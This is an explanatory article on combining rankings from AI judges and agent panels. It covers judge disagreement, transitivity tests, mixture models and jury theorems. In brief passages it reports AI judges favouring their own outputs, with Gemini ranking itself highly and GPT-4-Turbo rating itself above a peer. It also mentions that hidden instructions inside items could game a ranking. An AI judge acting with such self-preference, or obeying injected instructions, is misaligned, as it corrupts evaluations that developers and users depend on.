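# Combining the preference rankings of different AI agents into one ranking

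## How AI agents rank things and why their rankings are combined

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same things into one. It is an old problem in voting theory, where the rankings are voters' ballots, and biologists face it when different methods rank the same genes differently. Many of the rankings now come from AI systems. Developers use language models to rank answers, plans or other language models, and because the models' rankings differ, developers have to combine them.

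The disagreement is easiest to see when several judges look at the same material. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) describes a website where people submit a dataset and a question, two language models each produce a complete analysis, and the person picks the better one without knowing which model wrote which. People cast 2,038 votes on twelve models over four months. The researchers then showed 500 of these comparisons to three AI judges, again with the models' names hidden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the same winner as the person in 67.2% of the comparisons, MiMo V2.6 Pro in 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 66.2%.

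Next they used the Bradley–Terry model to fit one leaderboard to the people's 500 votes and one to each judge's. The model gives every item a single score and derives the chance of winning from the difference in scores. They compared leaderboards using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the people's leaderboard was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. So two judges one percentage point apart on single votes differed quite a lot in how closely their rankings matched the people's. Some of that difference is probably noise, because twelve models make 66 pairs and each pair was compared only seven or eight times on average. A second batch of human votes wouldn't reproduce the first order exactly either.

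But the disagreement also has a pattern. People chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of the comparisons where the counts differed, against 56.7% for the average judge. The judges leaned towards analyses with more tool calls, and their explanations dwell on validation and statistical support. In 37 comparisons the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. They went for the more correct one in 68% to 78% of these cases, and people did so in 40.5%. (That is a little unfair to the people, because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct.)

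The people may be mistaken, or they may want something else from a report. A person who missed a botched analysis because the charts looked good has made an error, but one who has to show the results to colleagues may reasonably care about charts. The votes alone don't show which is the case. This matters because averaging is a sensible way to cancel errors but a much less obvious way to settle a difference in aims. Separately, if all three judges reward the same signs of rigour for the same reasons, the second and third add little to the first.

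### Agents and what makes them differ

An *agent* is an AI system in a particular *configuration* that can compare or rank things, called *items*. The configuration consists of the base model, instructions, persona, tools, available information and sampling settings, which together determine how the agent behaves. Changing any of these creates a different agent, even if the base model stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) similarly defines a single judgment as a partly random outcome that depends on the question, the two responses, the prompt's wording and settings such as the model and the order of presentation.

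A *judge* is an agent that evaluates the outputs of other systems, and a *panel* is a set of agents whose judgements are combined. A *profile* is the list of their rankings, one from each agent. An *aggregation rule* turns the profile into one collective order, called the *consensus ranking*, even if no agent agrees with that order. In the DSArena case, the items are the twelve models and the profile consists of the three judges' leaderboards. Sun and colleagues did not combine the leaderboards, but they could have done so by averaging each model's position across the three, which is one possible aggregation rule.

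Each part of a configuration, including the base model, can change a judgement. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four judges compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher. Self-preference is the obvious explanation, but Ayyagari notes that a length limit cut off some of the answers and that judges may have treated these fragments differently.

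To test the effect of instructions, Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept the judge (GPT-4.1) and 500 pairs of answers fixed and changed only what the prompt asked for. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts. Rerunning the original setup unchanged also changed 21.2% of outcomes, so the instruction didn't cause most of that difference. Yorke puts the excess over such reruns at 6.7 percentage points. A setup that asked for a verdict without reasoning, and also dropped some other instructions, changed 41.6% of outcomes, mostly because the judge called a tie on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%.

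Giving a model a persona can greatly change its judgement. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment on a five-level scale. The comment attacked laws about what women may do with their bodies. With no persona, the model put 52% of its probability on the second most offensive level. With a man's profile in the prompt, it put 46% on the second mildest level. With a woman's profile, it put 84% on the mildest, although the four actual women who had rated the comment were split, with two choosing the mildest level, one the middle and one the most offensive.

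Tools let a judge check things it could otherwise only estimate. For example, a judge that can run code can count whether a reply kept to 200 words. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to run code to check whether replies followed instructions and whether intermediate calculations are correct. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes other uses, such as looking up medical evidence or legal documents before scoring.

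The information available to an agent can matter more than anything else on the list. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade answers about solar cells from six question-answering systems, one of which could query a database. The judge accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system with database access when it saw only the question and the answer. It accepted 26.0% when it could also see the retrieved passages and the database queries and results, and 0.8% when it was given the correct answer.

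Sampling settings can also affect a model's rankings, chiefly temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Yagubyan gave two small OpenAI models the same comparisons fifty times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the same model's majority verdict on that comparison. Setting the temperature to zero reduced these disagreements but did not eliminate them.

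However, a model's judgements can change without changing the ranking. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) gave six models five assessor roles, including a domain expert and a checker of evidence, and had them grade search results. The roles mostly changed how strict the grading was or what it emphasised. The order of the search systems stayed largely the same with the larger models but changed more with the smaller ones. Stricter grading doesn't affect the ranking if it lowers every grade equally.

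### Three ways to ask for a preference

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) sorts AI judging into listwise, pairwise and pointwise forms, and the three leave different records behind.

A full ranked list gives the order of every pair of items but not how far apart they are, so the first item may be far ahead of the second or barely ahead. To produce one, the agent also has to consider all the items together. Gasquez (2025), who built a tool for panels of ranking agents, warns in *Ranking with Agents* that putting everything into one long prompt confuses the model.

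In pairwise comparison, an agent looks at two items at a time and says which is better, or declares a tie if the prompt allows one. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items (ten items make 45 pairs), so evaluators often use only some of the pairs or compare every item with one baseline. The agent's answers can also be inconsistent. For example, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

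Numerical ratings record the sizes of the gaps between items as well as their order. But one agent's 6 may be another's 3, and ratings are often coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5 used only about twenty different values when it could give any score from 0 to 100. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell to 3.9% when it was asked directly which answer was better.

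Those extra decisions may be real preferences or guesses. Landesberg checked them against reference labels. Where the ratings had tied but the labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison picked a side almost every time and was right in 78.5% of those verdicts, so there were real differences that the ratings did not capture. Yagubyan's results suggest guessing. The two answers were close by design, with average scores only 0.19 or 0.36 points apart out of ten, and the judges still named winners. A declared winner can therefore mean very little when the items are close. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts both kinds of case as conflicts within the judge, including equal scores followed by a declared winner. The ranking an agent contributes to a profile thus depends partly on how somebody asked for it.

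### Counting the differences between two rankings

The *Kendall distance* between two rankings is the number of item pairs that they put in opposite order. Suppose one agent ranks four plans A, B, C, D from best to worst, and another ranks them C, A, B, D. Four items make six pairs:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A first | A first | no |
| A and C | A first | C first | yes |
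| A and D | A first | A first | no |
| B and C | B first | C first | yes |
| B and D | B first | B first | no |
| C and D | C first | C first | no |

The distance is 2. Identical rankings have distance 0, and a complete reversal of four items has distance 6. Researchers usually report a rescaled version, Kendall's τ, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for a reversal. With $n$ items, no ties and distance $d$,

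$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4d}{n(n-1)},$$

which gives 1/3 here.

Published τ values are easier to understand when converted back into pairs. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a τ of 0.64 on Arena-Hard, which means they ordered about 8 of the 45 model pairs oppositely. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed on about 13. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 differed on only about one pair, so the amount of disagreement depends on both the judges and the task. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on legal work at the level of a magistrate, reports an average τ of 0.913 between four judges, which means that two judges ordered roughly one pair in 23 oppositely on average.

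Han and colleagues' six systems make fifteen pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 ordered all fifteen correctly when it had the answer key, fourteen when it had retrieved material, and thirteen when it had only the question and answer. Without the key, a smaller judge, Qwen3-14B, ordered about seven pairs incorrectly. The system it ranked first answered from memory and was correct 4.2% of the time.

The measure gives the same penalty of 1 for swapping the top two items as for swapping the bottom two. Whether those swaps are equally bad depends on what someone uses the ranking for.

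### What hangs on the single order

The usual argument for a panel is that several judges should be less biased than one. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a mixed jury of smaller models outperformed a single large judge for as little as a seventh of the cost. Gasquez hopes that mixing providers will also make a ranking harder to game with instructions hidden inside an item. In Gasquez's own small test, which involved ordering ten Wikipedia articles by page views, a panel of three small agents reached a τ of 0.2 and a panel of ten reached 0.15. Several single models did worse than both panels, but two, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus, did better. Ten articles are too few to settle much, but the test shows that adding agents doesn't guarantee a better order.

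Combined rankings are most visible in model leaderboards. A leaderboard's order affects which model a company adopts and which training method counts as an improvement, but neighbouring models can be very close. When Yorke ran an unchanged judge three times, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models.

Panels of judges more often rank answers to a single prompt. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes the common method, which is to average the judges' probabilities for each pair and then fit one ranking to the averages. The ranking is used to choose which answer a user sees, or which of two answers a model in training learns to prefer. If the system shows only the top answer, mistakes in the order of the others don't affect the user. Landesberg's single judge chose among four answers by rating them, and achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would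 have brought.

Models can also rank one another, which is useful when there is no answer key. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of models to rank candidate models for a custom task, to help a developer choose one to deploy. In a check on thirteen models whose true accuracy was known, a plain average over the panel reached a τ of 0.76, which means that about nine of the 78 pairs were in the wrong order. However, a judge may be grading its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both judge and candidate in Ayyagari's experiment, and GPT-5.6 Luna was both in DSArena, where it came tenth of twelve on the people's full leaderboard.

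Teams of agents vote on what to do next. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) tested several ways for a team of Llama 3 agents to settle on a solution. Voting did better on logic tasks, while reaching agreement by discussion did better on knowledge tasks. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compares rules for picking one of eight candidate answers. Taking the answer that a judge ranked first gave 69.04% accuracy, 5.22 points more than taking the most common answer, because the judge could sometimes pick a correct answer when most candidates were wrong.

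The members of a team may also know different things. In *CollabSim* (2026), each agent gets its own document about the candidates for a role, and the group discusses the candidates before a final vote on who gets it. A disagreement may therefore only mean that an agent hasn't yet shared a fact. In *MASBench* (2026), five agents vote on possible meeting times, and a time wins only if all five approve it. If none does, the group discards the whole list, including any time that four agents could make, and proposes new times.

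## Whether one agent has a single ranking to contribute

Aggregation rules take one ranking from each agent, which assumes that each agent has one. A ranking is *transitive*: if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. An agent that answers questions about pairs may break this rule, and if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits its answers. (The same cycle can arise between voters who are each perfectly consistent, which is a separate problem for voting rules.)

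A single cycle is weak evidence that an agent has no single ranking, because language models answer partly at random, and one stray answer about two nearly tied options can create a cycle. A better test is to ask each question many times and measure how often the agent picks each option.

### What a single noisy score cannot produce

Suppose an agent picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the two, so at least 80%. In symbols, if $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least 1/2, then

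$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

If the agent picks A over C only 55% of the time, it falls 25 points short of 80%. Its majority answers still give the order A, B, C, with no cycle.

But a single score per item can't explain these figures. Suppose the agent adds fresh, independent noise to both scores at every comparison and picks the higher total. The chance that A wins then depends only on the gap between the scores, and a larger lead can't make A win less often. A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either, and A should beat C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, one version of this, predicts 92% (odds of 3 to 1 and 4 to 1 multiply to 12 to 1). A small sample may fall below 80% by luck, but the shortfall should disappear as the answers accumulate.

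An agent can produce these figures by mixing three orders, each of them transitive. If it follows A > B > C in 55% of its answers, B > C > A in 25% and C > A > B in 20%, it picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 55%.

### Testing seven models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such violations in seven open-weight models. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each of four sets of 50 items. Two sets had factual answers, with the model choosing the US city with more people in one and the isotope with the longer half-life in the other. In the remaining two, it chose the funnier joke or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's answers to them. Every pair appeared in four wordings and both presentation orders,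 with random letters as labels.

Their test first gives each item its average win rate against the other 49. It then fits a curve from the gap between two items' averages to the chance that one beats the other. The curve is non-parametric, so it can take any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers that chance. The researchers simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and compared their average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity with that of the real data. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

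Mixing several prompts could itself create this pattern, so the researchers repeated the test within each combination of wording and presentation order. The excess over the simulations remained statistically significant, but its size varied widely. The median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, so for practical purposes that model has a single ranking of cities.

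### How many orders a model seems to hold

To describe the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a *mixture Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each item several scores, one for each hidden order. The chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k} \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}} \right].$$

At each comparison, the agent draws order $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then tosses a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows that order's scores $\theta$. The coin toss accounts for cases where a model writes that it is picking at random. The fit allows up to five orders.

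The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of orders, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$. This is 1 if one order has all the weight, 2 if two orders share it equally, and 2.7 for the 55/25/20 mixture above.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
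| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure converged poorly.

Eight of the 28 fits produced a single order, but no model had a single order on all four tasks. The human answers to the Moral Machine gave a figure of 2.57 orders. The highest figures are the least certain, because the method recovered up to four orders well in trials on artificial data but did worse with five.

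Gemma 4 31B had more excess violations on the Moral Machine than GPT-OSS 20B (3.3 points versus 2.6), yet the fit gave Gemma one order and GPT-OSS nearly four. If Gemma has only one order, a mixture of orders can't explain its excess violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between items could look like extra orders, and that nothing outside the fitted answers confirms that the orders exist. They also fitted the mixture to answers pooled across prompts, so some of the orders may appear only with particular prompt wordings.

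Predicting hidden answers partly tests whether the mixture's extra orders are real. Each model was fitted to four fifths of the pairs and then used to predict all the answers for the remaining fifth, with each fifth hidden in turn. The mixture usually predicted as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry order. Its gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and cities, where the evidence for extra orders is therefore weaker.

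Gemma 4 31B's single order on the Moral Machine ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The largest component in the human answers, with 59% of the weight, is similar. Another, with 26%, ranks saving doctors and executives above saving children and pregnant women, so the two human components seem to reflect different values.

When ranking cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two orders with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main order. Denver is 19th, so the disagreement between these orders reflects confusion about a fact. Having a single order doesn't guarantee knowledge either. Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models have one order for half-lives because they know too little to be confused in several ways.

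Comparing the models' overall rankings can therefore be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings on the Moral Machine, but some of their component orders agree. The overall rankings of Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B look similar, even though some of their component orders disagree.

### Changing the question

A developer who asks whether a response is "clear" instead of "understandable" is unlikely to want a different judge, even though, strictly speaking, the new wording makes a new agent.

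In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five wordings of each judging prompt, with almost no randomness in sampling. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeating the same prompt gave 0.89, while changing the wording gave 0.40 on average. Ten people given the same set of wordings reached 0.80. In some settings, a new wording reversed which of two models was judged better. However, repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0.7 gave only 0.39, so ordinary sampling can change verdicts about as much as rewording does.

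In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), 25 judges answered each question twice in each of two wordings. The researchers subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself on the same wording from its disagreement across wordings. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the loss exceeded their threshold for practical importance in only two. The loss was largest for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at roughly three times the next largest. Yagubyan found that a second prompt changed the majority winner in 5 of 20 cases, although that prompt also asked for step-by-step evaluation.

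A judge's verdict can also depend on which answer it sees first, mostly when the two are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges compare pairs of school texts in both orders. On texts that teachers had ranked for readability, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict when the order was swapped in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of all pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their final rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Errors on close pairs have little effect on a ranking of items that differ widely, but they matter more on a leaderboard of similar models.

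*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied such a leaderboard with two judges that are now old, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models being compared were far apart and 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% throughout, and presentation order affected at least one comparison on over 96% of prompts. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive even where swapping the order of the answers didn't change its judgments, so order effects aren't the only cause.

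Averaging over all prompts removed the cycles between models, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, judging its own answers, scored itself level with GPT-4o. Two level models should do equally well against a third, but it gave GPT-4o a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus and itself a win rate of 0.72. Gaps like this are enough to make a ranking depend on which opponent the models are compared against. When Xu and colleagues ranked twenty models by win rate against one fixed opponent, changing the opponent left only 61% of models in the same position on average.

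Ties are another source of inconsistency. *TrustJudge* reports the share of four-answer sets that contained at least one violation of transitivity: 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B, 11.7% for GPT-4o, 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. With five answers per set, GPT-4o's figure was 24.3%. In most violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. That can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. The method also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, so order effects produced ties, which then produced intransitivity. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict cut GPT-4o's rate for sets of four from 11.7% to 2.8%.

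In the same experiments, ratings on a five-point scale conflicted with direct comparisons in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. Finer scales reduced these conflicts, partly because they produce fewer equal scores.

Personas can reverse the order. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), language models judged answers to programming problems on behalf of different users. They chose GPT-5.1 over GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of cases for a beginner and 91% for an advanced developer. A correct program automatically beat an incorrect one, so the personas only affected the remaining cases. Neutral rewording of the problems barely changed these figures (6% and 93%). Each persona also had its own weights for qualities such as clarity, but the researchers saw mostly similar trends without them. A beginner and an expert may well need different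 answers, so this reversal is much less worrying than one caused by replacing a word with a synonym.

### The most likely verdict or the mean

When a language model acts as a judge, its written verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Before writing a score, the model assigns a probability to every possible score, and developers can often read these probabilities. They usually take the most likely score, called the mode, but they can instead take the mean, which weights each score by its probability.

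Whether a judge's scores are summarized by the mode or the mean can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another answer a 6 with certainty. The first answer ranks higher by the mode (7 to 6) but lower by the mean (5.8 to 6).

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using a judge's mean score with using its most likely score, testing four judge models on answers that people had already compared. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons, the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3% when the models scored answers one at a time without first writing out their reasoning. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores were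 equal in 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 69% of those.

Asking for reasoning before the score concentrated the probabilities and often made the scores less accurate. Wang and colleagues think the model settles on one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. However, the smaller judges usually did better with reasoning when they had to name a winner directly.

These tests treat the people's choices as the correct answers, so the mean succeeds here at estimating those choices. If the probabilities are split because two standards of quality conflict, the mean is a compromise between the standards, and higher accuracy doesn't show that it is the right compromise.

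### When a ballot is already an average

Averaging the answers of the agent with the 55/25/20 mixture over many runs gives the ranking A, B, C. An agent that follows A, B, C every time submits the same ballot, so an aggregation rule treats the two identically, even though the first agent's answers follow an order with A last a quarter of the time. A panel of ten agents with mixtures like this could appear to agree completely, because the rule receives only their averaged rankings.

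If an agent's ranking changes between runs, a ballot from a single run depends on which order happens to come up. Checking that ballot for cycles may not reveal the problem. An agent that picked a random order at the start of each run and kept to it would never produce a cycle, but its ballots would be worthless.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, found a milder version of this when three small models compared homeless households by need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5 7B had the most repeatable ranking on all four, despite having the most cycles on three. They also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed constant as the number of cases grew, whereas it would shrink in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores. This is weak evidence against a single score, because they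 drew the smaller sets at random from the same cases, so the expected share of cyclic triples would be the same whatever caused the cycles.

A developer who keeps an agent's repeated answers can at least check whether the agent gave conflicting answers that its ballot doesn't show. How to resolve the conflict depends on its cause. More runs or better information may settle where Denver belongs, but more runs won't settle whether to protect children or doctors, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often the agent chooses each answer.

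## Two purposes: estimating a correct order and settling a disagreement

Agents can rank options differently because some are mistaken or because they have different values. A combined ranking can therefore either estimate an order that is correct regardless of what the agents think, or serve as a compromise between agents that want different things.

Suppose nine agents compare two proofs of the same theorem to pick the one with fewer errors. Six pick proof A and three pick proof B. Counting the errors would show which proof has fewer, so one group is wrong, and the votes are evidence about which group that is.

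Now suppose nine agents compare two replies to someone who has asked whether their first novel is ready for publishers, and must pick the kinder one. In reply A, the assistant praises the characters and avoids the question. In reply B, it gently tells the writer that the book needs another year of work. Again six pick A and three pick B, though all nine may understand both replies perfectly. The six care more about the writer's feelings today, and the three care more about sparing the writer many rejections.

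Majority rule picks A both times. The three votes for proof B are probably errors and can be disregarded once the estimate is made. The three votes for reply B, however, reflect a reasonable view of kindness, and a fair procedure might make room for it by showing both replies or asking the writer what they want. It would also make sense to give more weight to agents with a good record of finding errors in proofs, but there is no comparable record for judging kindness. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls these two ways of judging a combined ranking "objective" and "subjective" social choice.

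### Why pooling works when there is a correct answer

The classic argument for pooling is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Its main premises are that each voter is right more often than not, that the voters' errors are independent, and that the same answer is correct for all of them. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that the original form also requires equally able voters and exactly two options. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with each pair of added voters and approaches certainty.

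If each of nine agents picks the better proof 68% of the time, the majority is right when at least five of them are:

$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.68^{k}\, 0.32^{9-k} \approx 0.87.$$

The majority vote of three such agents would be correct 76% of the time, and that of twenty-five would be correct 97% of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards heads, which rarely lands tails more than half the time in a long run of tosses.

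The 87% is an average over close and lopsided votes. If the two proofs were equally likely to be better before the vote, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 68/32, and each vote for B divides them by 68/32. A 5–4 majority is right only 68% of the time, no better than a single agent, while a 6–3 majority is right 91% of the time. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses this kind of calculation to justify majority rule for finding the more likely of two orders.

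For longer rankings, the best estimate depends on how the agents make mistakes. If each extra pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor, the most likely true order is the one with the smallest total Kendall distance to the agents' rankings, a result that *Objective Social Choice* credits to Young. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which common voting rules give the most likely answer under some pattern of independent errors, and found that only some do. A rule can therefore be a reasonable compromise without being a good way to estimate the correct answer.

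### What fails without each premise

If agents are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine independent agents that are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 27% of the time. Even agents that do well overall can be right less than half the time on misleading questions. A majority vote can also do worse than its best member when agents differ in ability. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

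Independence is harder to achieve than it looks, because agents can make the same mistakes without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the common causes of error. For example, if nine agents have read the same misleading search result, adding a tenth that has also read it won't help much.

*First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) models a panel of people who each copy an AI adviser's answer with some probability. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of AI agents. Suppose nine agents and their adviser are each right 68% of the time on their own, and each agent copies the adviser half the time. Each agent is still right 68% of the time, but copying lowers the majority's accuracy from 87% to 72%. Adding more agents lowers it further, towards 68%, because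 the majority of a very large panel almost always matches the adviser's answer.

Something similar happened in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), where three classifiers built on one model identified speakers at city council meetings with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 87.7% of the time. The paper describes the correlation as weak, but it seems stronger than that. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came from seven model families but provided about as much information as two independent judges.

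The 68% in the calculation has no meaning without a common truth, because there is nothing for an agent to be right about. The majority may still have a good claim to get its way, but its size is not evidence that the minority is mistaken. Whether moral questions have correct answers is controversial, but often the problem is an ambiguous question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. "Which reply is better?" could mean which one the writer would enjoy more or which one would improve the book more. Once somebody chooses a meaning, there may be a fact to estimate.

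### More votes and the same disagreement

If 900 agents judged the replies to the novelist, perhaps 600 would pick A and 300 B. The extra votes would only measure the split more precisely, as extra runs of a single agent would.

The votes on the proofs would look much the same. If every agent is right 68% of the time, about 32% of a large panel will vote for the worse proof, however many agents join. Adding agents makes the majority less likely to be wrong, but the vote count doesn't show how likely that is.

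In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often independent, competent advisers will appear divided, meaning that at least two are on each side. By their formula, nine advisers who are each right 68% of the time will appear divided in 84% of cases. Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time will still appear divided in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost certain to be correct. A divided panel is therefore poor evidence that its members want different things.

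A compromise also depends on which agents are entitled to be counted, whereas an estimate only needs agents that are informative. A vote can serve both purposes when each agent votes for what it thinks its own user wants. Agents may misread their users, but under assumptions close to Condorcet's, a larger panel is better at finding what suits most users, though it doesn't help users whose interests conflict with the majority's.

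### When a judgement contains both

Code reviews often mix facts and preferences. Suppose one function is easy to read but crashes on an empty list, while another works but has cryptic variable names. A test is a better way than a vote to find out whether the first function crashes. How much the names matter depends partly on taste and on who will maintain the code. If a developer asks only which function is better, an agent that missed the crash may cast the same vote as one that noticed it but cares more about readability.

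Asking about correctness and style separately avoids this confusion. The developer can then pool the correctness judgements as estimates and treat the style rankings as preferences. Someone still has to decide how much style counts against correctness. Itzhak and colleagues decided this in advance by letting a correct program automatically beat an incorrect one, a rule few programmers would object to.

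Law exams are harder to divide up. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. All graders received the same questions, grading regulation, model answers and essays. They largely agreed on the ten essays for two of the questions. On the third question, three candidates reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation has no rule for that omission. Two examiners gave these essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2.

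Of the 26 models, 22 averaged between 5 and 8 on the three essays, at or near the two examiners' scores. Three averaged somewhat less. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the third examiner, with an average of 2.33, but its scores weren't consistently in that examiner's range. The regulation doesn't settle which examiners are right, so the agreement among the models mostly shows that they read the regulation the same way as the other two examiners. If the regulation did settle it, agreement among so many models might be good evidence that the third examiner was wrong.

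One dissenter and three essays are weak evidence for two schools of grading. But the third examiner agreed with the others on the other two questions, so general strictness doesn't explain the split. Averaging the scores would be a strange way to resolve it, because 7, 7 and 1 average to 5, a grade no examiner thought the essay deserved.

### Telling mistakes from different aims

Repeating each question, as in the tests of single agents, shows how much of the disagreement is noise. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that, in the worst case, a judge's scores were almost arbitrary from one run to the next. Two such judges may differ from each other no more than each differs between its own runs, in which case averaging more runs is a sensible remedy. If each judge gives the same verdict every time and the two still differ, noise isn't the explanation, but one of them may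 be consistently wrong.

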